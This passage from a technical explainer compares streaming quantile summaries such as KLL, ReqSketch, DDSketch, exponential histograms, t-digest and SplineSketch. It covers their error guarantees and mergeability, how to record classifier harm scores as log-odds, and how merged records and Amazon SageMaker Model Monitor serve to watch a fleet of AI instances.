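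| Response time x (s) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 12.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Estimate from odd positions | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Estimate from even positions | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The estimate is exact when the true rank is even. When the rank is odd, the estimate is one too high or one too low with equal probability, so the error averages zero. The size of the buffer doesn't affect this error, because an odd number of values at or below x always includes exactly one more odd position than even.

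If the coin toss selects the odd positions, the summary discards the 12-second response and its largest stored value is 1.9 seconds. Practical programs therefore record the minimum and maximum separately.

Values on level h, counting from 0, have weight 2^h, so a compaction there changes an estimated rank by 2^h or not at all. To merge two summaries, a program combines the buffers at each level and compacts any level that is too full, starting from the bottom. These compactions add the same kind of error as the ones before the merge, so the same analysis covers both.

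### Building the KLL sketch

Suppose every buffer holds 1,000 values and the stream contains 10 million. Level 0 fills 10,000 times, and each compaction shifts the rank of x by at most 1. Level 1 fills 5,000 times, and each compaction shifts the rank by at most 2. Each level can therefore contribute an error of up to about 10,000 ranks. Fourteen levels fill at least once, and if every error went the same way, the total would be about 133,000 ranks, or 1.3% of the data.

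The coin flips are independent, however, so most of the errors cancel and their variances add. Level 0 contributes at most 10,000 × 1² = 10,000 to the variance, while level 13, which fills up once, contributes up to 8,192², or about 67 million. The total is about 137 million, which gives a standard deviation of at most 11,700 ranks, or 0.12% of the data. The top three levels account for 86% of the variance.

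The lower levels thus take up most of the memory but cause little of the error. *Optimal Quantile Approximation in Streams* (Karnin, Lang and Liberty, 2016) therefore shrinks them. In its summary, known as KLL, each buffer can be two-thirds the size of the one above it. The total capacity is then at most three times that of the top buffer, or about 3,000 values instead of 15,000. Smaller buffers fill up more often, which roughly doubles the variance in this example and raises the standard deviation by about 40%. The ratio has to stay above one half, because at one half every level would contribute equally to the variance and the error would grow with the number of levels.

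The buffers on the lowest levels shrink to two values, and a compaction picks one of the two at random. A chain of ten such levels picks one value at random out of every 1,024. KLL replaces the chain with a random sampler that needs very little memory, so the size of the summary no longer depends on n.

The summary's size depends on δ, the probability that an estimate breaks the error limit. Karnin and colleagues give a fully mergeable version that stores O((1/ε) · (log log(1/δ))²) values. Another version replaces the top levels with a Greenwald–Khanna summary and stores only O((1/ε) · log log(1/δ)), which they prove is the least possible for methods that only compare values. The Greenwald–Khanna summary is not known to be fully mergeable, so neither is this version. Programmers commonly implement the simpler first version, according to *Learned Interpolation for Better Streaming Quantile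 Approximation with Worst-Case Guarantees* (2023), and a fleet needs that version because its summaries must be merged. Both bounds apply to a single estimate. Replacing δ with δε extends the guarantee to all quantiles at once and increases the size only slightly.

A plain random sample would also work, but it needs about 1/ε² values, or a million for an error of 0.1%, while KLL needs a few thousand. *Streaming Quantiles Algorithms with Small Space and Update Time* (2019) describes changes that roughly halve KLL's error in practice. One change is to flip a coin only at every other compaction on a level and use the opposite result in between, so that consecutive errors tend to cancel. Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor uses KLL.

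### An error of 10,000 ranks in a tail of 1,000 values

KLL allows the same rank error at every quantile. This is harmless in the middle of the data. With 10 million outputs and an error of 0.1%, an estimate of the median may be off by up to 10,000 ranks, so it lies between the 0.499 and 0.501 quantiles.

But only 1,000 of the 10 million outputs lie above the 0.9999 quantile. An error of 10,000 ranks means the answer could be anything from the 0.9989 quantile to the maximum. Apache DataSketches' *Introduction to the Quantile Sketches*, the guide to an open-source library of such summaries, gives a similar example in which the rank error is 1%, so an estimated rank of 0.99 could be anywhere from 0.98 to 1.00, with 99% confidence.

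In the previous section's example, output lengths followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 200 tokens. Its 0.9989 quantile is 1,362 tokens and its 0.9999 quantile is 1,842, while the longest of 10 million outputs would typically be around 3,300. Response times can rise even faster in the tail. *Relative Error Streaming Quantiles* (Cormode, Karnin and colleagues, 2020) cites web response times whose 98.5th percentile was 2 seconds and whose 99.5th was 20 seconds. A summary with a rank error of 0.5% could return either figure for the 99th percentile.

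Repeated halving causes this. After 14 compactions, a stored value represents 16,384 outputs, sixteen times the 1,000 outputs above the 0.9999 quantile. If all 1,000 went through 14 compactions, an average of 0.06 would remain.

A smaller ε would help, but to get within 10 ranks the operator would need an ε of one in a million, and the summary would grow from a few thousand values to a few million, a large part of the raw data. Keeping the 1,000 largest values exactly would take far less space, and such lists are easy to merge. But when the fleet has produced 100 million outputs, 10,000 of them lie above the 0.9999 quantile, so the list is too short to reach it.

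### Relative rank error

A better approach is to keep the largest values exactly and thin out the rest gradually. Under a limit on *relative rank error*, the estimated rank of a value with rank R from the top can be off by at most εR. With ε at 1%, the estimate can be off by up to 10 at rank 1,000 and up to 1,000 at rank 100,000. For the top 99 values, the permitted error is less than 1, so the estimate must be exact because ranks are whole numbers. A randomised method meets these limits with high probability.

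In 10 million outputs, the 0.9999 quantile is then accurate to within about 10 ranks, and the 0.999999 quantile, which has only ten values above it, is exact. In exchange, the summary is less accurate in the middle of the distribution. At the median, the permitted error is 50,000 ranks, or 0.5% of the data.

Cormode and colleagues describe a nearly ideal summary for someone who already has all the data in sorted order. With ε at 1%, it contains:

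- each of the 200 largest values, with weight 1
- every second value of the next 200, with weight 2
- every fourth value of the next 400, with weight 4
- every eighth value of the next 800, with weight 8, and so on.

Each new line covers as many values as all the previous lines combined, but stores only 100 of them. The summary therefore contains about 1,750 values for a stream of 10 million, and about 2,550 for the 2.5 billion messages in the earlier example of a day's traffic.

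This growth is unavoidable. Cormode and colleagues prove that any summary with a relative rank error of ε at all ranks needs memory that grows at least in proportion to (1/ε) log(εn), even if it uses random numbers and has access to all the data at once. If a summary of fixed size could keep the 1% limit however long the stream became, someone could use it to store an unlimited list of numbers. They would build a stream in which the 12 largest numbers on the list appear once each, the next 12 twice each, the next 12 four times each, and so on. For a number that appears 2^i times, the permitted rank error is less than a quarter of 2^i, which is too small to confuse it with its neighbours, so they could recover the whole list from the estimated ranks. Each extra group of 12 roughly doubles the length of the stream and adds 12 numbers that the summary has to encode, so its memory must grow.

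A record of fixed size, like those of the Incremental Quantile method, therefore cannot keep this guarantee for arbitrarily long streams. An operator can reserve enough memory for the longest expected stream, which need not be much because the required size grows logarithmically, but the guarantee does not extend beyond that length. The proof also assumes that the data can take many different values, so it does not apply to the judge with five possible harm scores.

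### ReqSketch leaves the extreme values alone

Cormode and colleagues built ReqSketch from compactors that never touch one end of the buffer. They describe it for the smallest values, but reversing the sort order makes it work for the upper tail.

With the eight response times, a simple version would leave the four largest (0.8, 1.2, 1.9 and 12.0 seconds) in the buffer and compact only 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Two of those would move up a level with weight 2. The total weight is again 8, and the four largest values still have exact ranks, counting from the top. If a 15-second response arrives later, it replaces 0.8 seconds among the four largest, and 0.8 becomes eligible for compaction.

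This simple version keeps the relative guarantee, but it needs about (1/ε²) · log(ε²n) values. At an ε of 1%, 1/ε² is 10,000, while 1/ε is 100. ReqSketch avoids the squared factor by varying how much of the lower half it compacts. It divides that half into sections of k values. The section with the smallest values is included in every compaction, the next in every second compaction, the third in every fourth, and so on. Over the first eight compactions, the number of sections included is 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 and 4. Values close to the protected half are therefore rarely compacted.

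This schedule limits the error of a value with rank R from the top. At level h, at most about R/(k · 2^h) compactions can affect the value's estimated rank, because each corresponds to a separate set of k values at least as large as it. Each compaction changes the estimate by 2^h, so the level adds at most about (R/k) · 2^h to the variance. If each buffer has size B, the value always falls in the protected half above the level where 2^h is about R/B, so those levels add no error. The highest level that does add error dominates the sum, so the variance is about R²/(kB). The standard deviation is therefore proportional to R, as a relative guarantee requires.

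B has to grow slowly with the stream to make room for more sections, and the number of levels grows too. ReqSketch stores O((1/ε) · log^1.5(εn) · √log(1/δ)) values. The user does not need to know n in advance, because the program can enlarge the buffers as data accumulate.

ReqSketch is also fully mergeable, but its compaction schedule makes merging more complicated than in KLL. Each compactor has a counter that determines how many sections to compact next. To merge two compactors, a program pools their values and combines their counters with a bitwise OR, which sets each binary digit to 1 if it is 1 in either counter. For example, counters of 5 (binary 101) and 3 (binary 011) become 7 (binary 111). After a merge, the counter no longer equals the number of past compactions, and the proof that the error limit still holds is long.

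In practice ReqSketch does much better than its worst case. Cormode, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Theory meets Practice at the Median*, found that on randomly ordered data the standard deviation of its error was less than a tenth of what the mathematical analysis predicted. None of the other orderings they tried gave a larger error. In one test, the summary of about a million values took about 2.5 kilobytes, roughly the same as a t-digest, a popular summary that doesn't guarantee the rank of the value it returns. ReqSketch is part of the Apache DataSketches library, and users choose which end of the data gets the high accuracy, according to the library's *ReqSketch* page.

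### Adaptive compactors

In ReqSketch, the compaction schedule depends on the number of compactions, not on which values arrive. *Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Seamless Mergeability via Adaptive Compactors* (Domes and Veselý, 2025) makes the schedule depend on the data. After a compaction, its *adaptive compactor* stores a marker, which for the upper tail is a copy of the largest value removed, and attaches it to a section of larger values still in the buffer. The next compaction starts from the smallest values and goes up as far as the first section without a marker.

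A program can then merge two compactors simply by merging their sorted lists of values and their lists of markers, and working out again which sections the markers belong to. The proof of full mergeability also becomes much simpler. Large values help the compactor too, because they push the marked sections down towards the end where compaction takes place, as if fewer compactions had happened.

The 2025 summary needed as much space as ReqSketch in general. In October 2026 the same researchers published a smaller one. Domes and Veselý (2026), in *Almost Optimal Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Full Mergeability*, give each level more or less room depending on its markers and those of the levels above. The summary stores

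O((1/ε) · log(εn) · log log(1/δ) · (log log(1/δ) + log(1/ε) + log log(εn)))

values. Gribelyuk, Sawettamalya, Wu and Yu had come close to this in 2025, but their method has no merge operation, and Domes and Veselý know of no program that implements it. The table separates the dependence on each quantity. The last row is the lower bound for randomised one-pass methods that only compare values.

| Summary | Growth with n | Growth with 1/ε | Growth with 1/δ | Fully mergeable |
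|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReqSketch | log^1.5 n | 1/ε | √log(1/δ) | Yes |
| Gribelyuk and colleagues | log n · log log n | (1/ε) · log²(1/ε) | (log log(1/δ))³ | No |
| Domes and Veselý, 2026 | log n · log log n | (1/ε) · log(1/ε) | (log log(1/δ))² | Yes |
| Lower bound | log n | 1/ε | log log(1/δ) | – |

For very long streams, the new summary must eventually be smaller than ReqSketch, but the formulas do not show that it is smaller for a real fleet. If we ignore δ and the constant factors, then for 2.5 billion outputs and an ε of 1%, ReqSketch's formula is about 5 times the lower bound and the new summary's is about 11 times. Here the log(1/ε) term alone is larger than the √log(εn) it helps to replace.

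Experiments are a better guide here. Domes and Veselý compared simple Python versions of ReqSketch and the new summary on sorted, reverse-sorted and random streams of up to a billion values. When each summary read a single stream, the errors were similar. When they built each summary by merging others that covered similar numbers of values, the new one had about half ReqSketch's error. A fleet with evenly shared traffic is close to this case. Merging 10,000 instances in pairs takes 14 rounds, and in each round most of the summaries being merged cover similar amounts of data. The 2025 paper also contains a proof that its own version needs less space when merging follows this pattern. The experimental results are early and come from untuned programs, and Domes and Veselý leave a full comparison to future work. For now, only ReqSketch has a production-quality implementation.

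Domes and Veselý also found a gap in the published error analysis of ReqSketch. The analysis first assumes that the number of values roughly halves at each level, then treats the coin flips as independent, even though whether the number halves depends on those flips. Their own proof avoids this problem, and they expect the same approach to repair the older proof, with only constant factors changed.

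Their guarantee requires that the data not depend on the coin flips. In a live system, a load balancer that redirects requests according to the summary's estimates would break this condition, because later response times would depend partly on earlier coin flips. It is unclear how much harm this would do in practice.

An operator also cannot remove data from a summary afterwards. Domes and Veselý point out that no summary much smaller than the data can keep a relative guarantee if users may delete values. With such a summary, someone could recover the entire stream by repeatedly asking for the largest value and deleting it. If a classifier turns out to have been faulty for an hour, the operator cannot subtract that hour's harm scores from a merged summary, but can merge the other hourly summaries again if they were kept.

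## Summaries built from value buckets and weighted averages

ReqSketch limits the rank error, but people waiting for a response notice how many seconds it takes. Engineers at the monitoring company Datadog first used a version of the Greenwald–Khanna summary and found its errors at high quantiles unacceptable. *DDSketch* (Masson, Rim and Lee, 2019) describes the replacement, which limits the value error to a fixed fraction of the true quantile. The web response times in the previous section, where the answer could be anything from 2 to 20 seconds, come from this paper. If the true figure was 10 seconds, a summary with a value error of at most 1% would return a value between 9.9 and 10.1 seconds.

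DDSketch and the other summaries in this section do arithmetic on the values instead of only comparing them. Their accuracy therefore depends on the data's scale, which matters a lot for harm scores.

### Buckets that widen with the value

Let a be the permitted value error, so that a = 0.01 means 1%. DDSketch divides the positive numbers into buckets, and the upper edge of each bucket is γ times its lower edge, where

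γ = (1 + a) / (1 − a)

Bucket i covers the values above γ^(i−1), up to and including γ^i, so a value x goes into bucket ceil(log x / log γ), where ceil rounds up. The summary stores a count for each bucket. To find a quantile, a program adds up the counts from the lowest bucket until the total reaches the quantile's rank, then returns (1 − a) · γ^i for that bucket. The relative error is largest when the true value is at either edge of the bucket, where it equals a.

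When a is 1%, γ is 1.0202. For the 12-second response in the opening example, log 12 / log γ is 124.2, so the response goes into bucket 125, which runs from 11.94 to 12.18 seconds. The program would return 12.06 seconds.

Response times from 1 millisecond to 1 hour span a factor of 3.6 million, so covering them takes log 3,600,000 / log γ, or about 755, buckets. At 8 bytes each, these take about 6 kilobytes. Masson and colleagues suggest 2,048 buckets, which they say cover 80 microseconds to 1 year, though by their own formula that range needs only about 1,335.

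The bucket edges do not depend on the data, so a server can merge two records by adding their counts. Merging requires no random choices, and in any order it gives the same record that a single program would have made from all the data. Unlike with the summaries in the previous section, an operator who still has the record of a faulty hour can remove it from the merged record by subtracting its counts.

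In exchange, DDSketch guarantees nothing about rank. If half of all responses take between 1.005 and 1.015 seconds, they all fall in one bucket, and the summary cannot distinguish their ranks. The guarantee on value error also depends on where the measurements start, as Cormode and colleagues point out. If a program starts its clock 10 seconds too early, it records a 1-second response as 11 seconds, and the permitted error grows from 10 to 110 milliseconds.

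Masson and colleagues compared DDSketch with three other summaries:

- HDR Histogram, which also uses buckets but covers a limited range
- GKArray, a version of the Greenwald–Khanna summary
- the Moments sketch, which stores averages of powers of the data and reconstructs a distribution from them.

Tests of DDSketch against GKArray, the Moments sketch and HDR Histogram used random numbers from a Pareto distribution, household electricity readings, and the durations of requests that Datadog had traced, which ranged from 100 nanoseconds to about half an hour. On the Pareto numbers and the request durations, some quantile estimates from GKArray and the Moments sketch were wrong by several orders of magnitude, while DDSketch stayed within 1%. HDR Histogram was also accurate, but it was much larger than DDSketch and sometimes took more than ten times as long to merge. DDSketch took about 10 microseconds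 to merge two records that each summarized up to 50 million values, but its records were much larger than those of GKArray and the Moments sketch.

For exponential data, such as the output lengths of ordinary language models, Masson and colleagues calculate that 273 buckets are almost certainly enough to estimate the upper half of a million values to within 1%. Pareto data need more buckets, but ten billion Pareto values filled only about 900 in practice.

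Masson and colleagues also found that DDSketch's rank error was smaller than GKArray's at the higher quantiles. Łukasiewicz and colleagues measured rank error across the whole distribution and found DDSketch 10 to 100 times worse than KLL. The two results are compatible because GKArray had a loose rank error of 1%, and Masson and colleagues' data were mostly so spread out that any one bucket held only a small share of the values.

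### When the buckets run out

In the worst case every new value opens a new bucket, so users can limit DDSketch to m buckets. When a new value would exceed the limit, DDSketch adds the lowest bucket's count to the next bucket up. Low quantiles then lose their accuracy guarantee, but a quantile keeps it if the maximum is at most γ^(m−1) times its value. With 2,048 buckets and a 1% error, that factor is about 6 × 10^17, and Masson and colleagues never reached the limit in their experiments. With 160 buckets the factor is 24, so if the slowest response took 60 seconds, only quantiles of 2.5 seconds or more would be guaranteed accurate to within 1%.

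*UDDSketch* (Epicoco, Melle and colleagues, 2020) spreads the loss evenly instead. When space runs out, it combines all the buckets in pairs, so that bucket i becomes part of bucket ceil(i/2). The ratio between edges rises from γ to γ², and the value error rises from a to 2a / (1 + a²), which is almost exactly double when a is small. If response times again run from 1 millisecond to 1 hour and the limit is 160 buckets, three rounds of pairing reduce the 755 buckets to about 95 and raise the error from 1% to 8%.

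Epicoco and colleagues prove a limit for every quantile and any distribution. If the data lie between x_min and x_max, the error is at most

(G² − 1) / (G² + 1), where G = (x_max / x_min)^(1/m)

In this example the limit is 9.4%. The paper also gives a formula for choosing a starting error a that leads to the desired final error after k rounds, but the formula contains a mistake. Under the paper's own doubling rule, the final error is tanh(2^k · artanh a), but the printed formula has 2^(k−1) instead of 2^k. Code that copies the printed version will end up with about twice the intended error.

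In tests on 15 standard distributions, with 10 million values from each, UDDSketch was more accurate overall, and DDSketch did especially badly around the median. But the main comparison used a target error of 0.1% and 1,024 buckets, and with those settings DDSketch can guarantee that error only for quantiles within a factor of about eight of the maximum. The tests also covered only every tenth percentile, from the minimum to the maximum. For the 0.999 quantile of response times, DDSketch's rule is better because it keeps the error at that quantile to 1%.

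### Histograms in monitoring software

Common monitoring programs use nearly the same design under the name *exponential histogram*. OpenTelemetry's *Metrics Data Model* sets the ratio between bucket edges to 2^(2^−s), where s is a whole number called the scale. Scale 3 has eight buckets per doubling and a ratio of 1.0905, which gives a value error of 4.3%, according to OpenTelemetry's *Exponential Histograms*. An operator who wants an error below 1% needs scale 6, which has 64 buckets per doubling.

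Every bucket edge at one scale is also an edge at all finer scales, so a server can merge a scale-5 record with a scale-3 record by first combining each group of four scale-5 buckets into one. The result is the same as if both instances had used scale 3 from the start. Prometheus' *Native Histograms* describes records with the same edges. These records have been a stable feature since version 3.8 and convert easily to OpenTelemetry's format. Elastic's *Exponential histogram field type* is also compatible with that format.

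OpenTelemetry's default limit is 160 buckets, which at scale 3 cover twenty doublings, or 1 millisecond to about 17 minutes. A single response that took an hour would force the whole histogram down to scale 2 and raise the error to 8.6%. Prometheus' Go library sets no limit by default. If the user sets one, the library can first clear the histogram and start again if enough time has passed since the last reset. It can also widen the *zero bucket*, which holds values at or near zero. It combines buckets in pairs only if these measures are not enough.

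Many programs still use histograms with a few hand-picked bucket edges. These can distort percentiles badly, because the server has to estimate where values lie within a wide bucket. Prometheus gives an example with edges at 100, 200, 300 and 450 milliseconds, in which nearly every request takes about 220 milliseconds. The server's calculation spreads the requests evenly between 200 and 300, which puts the 95th percentile at 295 milliseconds, just under the 300-millisecond target. If a routing change then adds 100 milliseconds to every request, the true 95th percentile is 320, but the server reports 443. An exponential histogram at scale 3 gives 228 and 323 for the two cases. The coarse histogram still shows correctly which side of the target the percentile is on, because 300 is one of its edges.

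OpenTelemetry's *Histograms vs Summaries* understates how far off interpolation can be in one of its examples. The 90th percentile is the 24th of 80 requests in the bucket from 300 to 500 milliseconds, and interpolation puts it at 360. The page gives the largest possible error as 60 milliseconds, the distance to the bucket's lower edge. But the true value could be just under 500, which would make the error almost 140 milliseconds.

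Hand-picked bucket edges also make merging unreliable. If two instances use different edges, Prometheus has to reconcile them, and the result may be a single bucket that contains every observation.

### Exact counts and the right scale for harm scores

The count of values above a bucket edge is exact, even after any number of merges, as long as no program has combined the buckets on either side of that edge. An operator can therefore count how many outputs scored above a threshold if the threshold is an edge. UDDSketch and exponential histograms both keep the edge at 1 (γ^0) however many times they combine neighboring buckets in pairs, so an operator can divide every value by the threshold before recording it, which moves the threshold to 1. Rounding can still cause small errors, because OpenTelemetry lets programs calculate bucket numbers approximately, and a value very close to an edge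 may end up in the neighboring bucket.

Quantiles of harm scores are harder, because DDSketch's buckets are narrow near 0 and the scores of interest are near 1. With a value error of 1%, one bucket covers all scores from 0.9802 to 1, so the program returns 0.99 for both 0.990 and 0.999. If the scores are probabilities, the odds that the output is harmful are 99 to 1 for the first and 999 to 1 for the second, about a tenfold difference. Reporting the scores as percentages would hardly help, because 99 and 99.9 would go into adjacent buckets, 230 and 231.

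The summary should therefore hold 1 minus the score, or the log-odds, which is the logit from the Incremental Quantile method.

| Score | Bucket of the score | 1 − score | Bucket of 1 − score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −5 | 0.1 | −115 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | −230 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 0.001 | −345 | 6.9 |
| 0.999999 | 0 | 0.000001 | −690 | 13.8 |

Recording 1 − score puts scores of 0.990 and 0.999 in buckets 115 apart, but it reverses the order, so the most suspicious outputs have the smallest values. If DDSketch ran out of space, its usual rule would combine the lowest buckets first, including the ones that hold these outputs. Prometheus could also absorb them into a widened zero bucket. Datadog's Java version of DDSketch can combine the highest buckets first instead.

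Log-odds keep scores in their original order. The simplest way to store them is in buckets of equal width. With a width of 0.02, this is the same as running DDSketch on the odds, score / (1 − score), with a 1% relative error. Running DDSketch on the log-odds themselves works less well, because scores below 0.5 have negative log-odds and need a second set of buckets, and a 1% error in a log-odds of 13.8 changes the odds by about 15%.

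The program should calculate the log-odds from the classifier's raw output, before rounding. Bfloat16, a number format common in language models, has no values between 0.996 and 1, so a score of 0.999 rounds to 1 and its log-odds become infinite. The extra buckets in a finer scale also record only noise unless the classifier can tell such outputs apart, for example if outputs that score 0.999 are harmful more often than those that score 0.99.

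### How a t-digest works

The t-digest, which appeared briefly in the previous section, stores weighted averages. Each *centroid* consists of the mean of a group of nearby values and a weight, the number of values in the group. The ten response times from the opening example could become five centroids:

| Mean (s) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.55 | 12.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

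To estimate the rank of a value, a program adds up the weights of the centroids below it and interpolates linearly between the centroids on either side.

A *scale function* k(q) controls how large each centroid may become. If a centroid covers the data from level q₁ to level q₂, then k(q₂) − k(q₁) can be at most 1/δ, where δ is roughly the maximum number of centroids. Centroids must therefore be small where k rises steeply. A common choice for k is the logit of q divided by a number that depends on the length of the stream. Its slope is proportional to 1 / (q(1 − q)), so a centroid near the 0.99 quantile can hold only about 1/25 as many values as one near the median, and a centroid near the 0.999 quantile only about 1/250 as many. Other scale functions keep centroids small at only one end, which suits an operator who watches the upper tail.

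To add new values or another digest, the usual implementation pools all the centroids, sorts them by mean and combines neighbours wherever the scale function allows. Merging preserves the limits on the centroids' weights. But like the Incremental Quantile method, a t-digest has no accuracy guarantee even before merging, so it is not mergeable in the strict sense. Even so, its users include Microsoft, Facebook and Google, according to Łukasiewicz and colleagues.

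### Data that make a t-digest fail

The centroids are sorted by their means, but the values they represent can overlap. Suppose one centroid represents one 0 and nine 10s, so its mean is 9. Someone then adds one 9.1 and nine 9.9s, which form a second centroid with a mean of 9.82. Only two of the twenty values, 0 and 9.1, are below 9.85. But both centroid means are below 9.85, so the t-digest counts all twenty values if we ignore interpolation. The next ten values can go between 9.82 and 9.9, and each such round adds about nine ranks to the error.

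Cormode and colleagues turned this idea into a general attack. They showed that the rank error can come arbitrarily close to 100% of the data for two of the standard scale functions, and arbitrarily close to 50% for the logit function. Allowing more centroids does not help and can make the worst case worse.

The attack is hard to carry out because the gap shrinks so quickly that ordinary floating-point numbers are too imprecise to represent it after a few rounds. Cormode and colleagues got around this by working close to zero, where floating-point numbers are more finely spaced, and they demonstrated the attack on a scale function that treats all quantiles alike. They think that pushing the error into the tails of a digest designed to keep its tails accurate would require higher-precision arithmetic.

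Random data can also cause large errors in a t-digest if they are spread out enough. Cormode and colleagues drew about a million numbers, positive and negative, with sizes from 10^−302 to 10^302. At the 0.8 quantile, the t-digest's error approached 30 percentage points. Always returning the maximum would have given an error of 20 points. In one trial, about 40% of the numbers lay between 0 and 10^−101, but none of the centroids did, because averaging a tiny number with a much larger one leaves almost no trace of the tiny one. A ReqSketch of about the same size remained accurate at the high quantiles.

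Cormode and colleagues say that real data hardly ever look like this. When they limited the sizes to between 10^−10 and 10^10, the t-digest was clearly more accurate than ReqSketch, though ReqSketch was more than twice as fast at adding values. They conclude that teams already using t-digest should not be much troubled by these failures, but that ReqSketch is safer where someone needs a guarantee. Two of the four researchers had helped invent ReqSketch and the other two had deployed t-digest at the software company Splunk, and they declared both interests. According to Domes and Veselý, t-digest still has no guarantee.

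Harm scores span too narrow a range to cause these failures. In single precision, the largest score below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10^−8, so the nonzero values of 1 − score cover only about seven powers of ten. Log-odds cover even less, since a log-odds of 50 means odds of more than 10^21 to 1. Log-odds also suit a t-digest better than odds do, because a t-digest takes averages. The mean of odds of 99 and 999,999 is about 500,000, which barely depends on the smaller value. The corresponding log-odds are 4.6 and 13.8, and their mean of 9.2 reflects both. A t-digest should work well for harm scores on this scale, but this expectation is based on ordinary data and isn't guaranteed.

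### SplineSketch

SplineSketch, a 2025 summary that joins points on the distribution function with cubic curves, is designed to combine the t-digest's practical accuracy with an error guarantee. It keeps k buckets. In the version that Łukasiewicz and colleagues tested, the program normally splits a bucket when it holds more than 3n/k of the n values. It can also split a bucket with somewhat fewer values if the distribution bends so sharply there that the curve is likely to fit badly. For each split, the program must join two neighbouring buckets elsewhere. Repeatedly splitting and joining in the same place would accumulate errors, so the program does not remove the edges of a newly split bucket until the stream has grown further.

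The rank error is then at most proportional to (n/k) · log A, where A is the range of the data divided by the smallest gap between two different values. In practice it was much smaller. On most of the real and synthetic data, SplineSketch's error was 2 to 20 times smaller than that of a t-digest of the same size, and typically 10 to 1,000 times smaller than KLL's.

These results provide little information about extreme tails. Łukasiewicz and colleagues were interested in rank error across the whole distribution, so they ran the t-digest with the scale function that treats all quantiles alike. They measured the error at 100,000 evenly spaced ranks, of which only about ten lie above the 0.9999 quantile. SplineSketch's splitting rules also emphasize the whole distribution. With 10 million outputs and 100 buckets, the program never splits a bucket that holds fewer than 200,000 values. The 1,000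 outputs above the 0.9999 quantile may therefore all be in one bucket, where the summary can estimate their positions only from the curve.

Merging is also less developed. The proof covers only merges of summaries that represent similar numbers of values, so it excludes merging a quiet instance's summary with a busy one's, and it adds another term to the error limit. Merging two summaries took up to hundreds of microseconds in the prototype, which Łukasiewicz and colleagues have yet to optimise. Values that occur very often, such as the lengths of outputs that hit the maximum, need a separate list, which slows updates and merges further.

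## What merged summaries show about a fleet of AI instances

After choosing a summary, an operator must decide what each record covers, because a server can combine records later but cannot split them. A practical choice is for each instance to keep one record per metric, model version and hour. If an instance switches to a new version partway through an hour, it closes its current records and starts new ones.

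### From one instance to the whole fleet

In the example of 10,000 instances answering 2.5 billion messages a day, five metrics produce 1.2 million records a day. At about 3 kilobytes each, they take up 3.6 gigabytes, compared with 100 gigabytes for the raw numbers. Every hour, a server in each region merges its instances' records, keeping model versions separate, and a central server then merges the regional records. With 20 regions and two versions in use, a day of regional records takes up about 14 megabytes. The operator can keep those for years and delete the instances' own records after a few weeks.

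If the summaries are KLL sketches, merging them does not loosen the bound on rank error, and the operator can later regroup the regional records, for example by hour across a week.

Engineers can use the records to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the instances made them. *DataSketches KLL Sketch module*, a page in the manual for the database Apache Druid, lists quantiles, ranks, histograms and distribution functions among the things that can be computed from stored sketches. If an engineer learns in December that users give up after 8 seconds, she can still use the October records to estimate the share of responses that took longer, even though nobody had set a threshold at 8 seconds.

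Separate summaries don't show how two metrics are related. If 1% of requests had prompts of more than 50,000 tokens and 1% took more than 30 seconds, these could be the same requests or entirely different ones, and the two summaries would look the same either way. To tell which is true, the operator must have kept separate response-time summaries for different ranges of prompt length from the start. Each added label multiplies the number of summaries, so four ranges of length and ten types of customer turn one summary into forty. The summaries also contain no text, so an engineer who finds a strange peak can't read the conversations behind it unless another system stored them.

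### Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor

Amazon launched Model Monitor in December 2019, and Nigenda and colleagues described it after more than two years of use. A program on each server writes requests and responses to disk, and a background process uploads them to Amazon's storage service, into a separate folder for each hour. An hourly job then analyses the latest folder, starting after a random delay of up to 20 minutes so that customers' jobs don't all start at once. Nigenda and colleagues found that processor and memory use differed by less than 1% between servers with and without this data collection.

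Unlike the email monitoring system, this design sends raw data to a central store, though customers can choose to capture only a fraction of it. The summaries mainly save work later, since answering a question about a whole month requires merging about 720 hourly records instead of rereading every request.

The record for each numerical column holds the counts of present and missing values, the mean, sum, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, and a KLL sketch, according to *Schema for Statistics (statistics.json file)* in Amazon Web Services' manual. The Model Monitor team added its version of KLL to Deequ, an open-source library for checking data quality. Users can save the sketch as readable text and analyse it with their own code.

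KLL suits users who would accept any value between the 49th and 51st percentiles as the median. For tail values such as the 99.9th percentile, Nigenda and colleagues refer readers to the research behind ReqSketch.

Model Monitor also keeps a sample of the raw data for statistics that have no suitable sketch. A sample keeps each request's values together, so it can show whether the slow requests had long prompts. It is much less useful for rare events, because a random sample of 10,000 outputs has about a 1% chance of including an output of a kind that occurs once in a million.

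Nigenda and colleagues tested when to retrain a model in a simulation where the correct relationship between input and output shifted after every 100 examples. They compared retraining at fixed intervals with retraining whenever the error over the last 100 examples exceeded a threshold. For the same number of retrainings, the threshold strategy had clearly lower errors. But it needs the correct answer to every example, which a chatbot's operator rarely has.

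They also tested alarms for bias, using public data in which the rate of positive labels differed by 0.199 between two groups. An alarm was due if the difference exceeded a set limit. With about 2,000 examples, the alarms were almost always right. With 200, they were right more than 80% of the time at limits of zero and 0.219, and slightly less reliable at 0.109.

Nigenda and colleagues chose 200 examples and five rounds of resampling, even though five rounds was the only setting that still caused false alarms with larger samples. An hourly check with a false-alarm rate just under 20% would raise four or five false alarms a day. The test was hard, however, because the true difference was so close to the limit. Neither experiment measured how well the service detects drift from KLL sketches.

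Monitoring text required more work from customers, who had to supply their own analysis program. Nigenda and colleagues show how to convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and raise an alarm when new texts become less similar to the training texts. Only one in three customers supplied their own analysis program for any purpose.

Amazon closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Container Contract Outputs*. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* suggests replacements that still compare distributions for models that make numerical predictions. For language models, the replacements add evaluations of safety, relevance and fluency.

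### Measuring drift from two summaries

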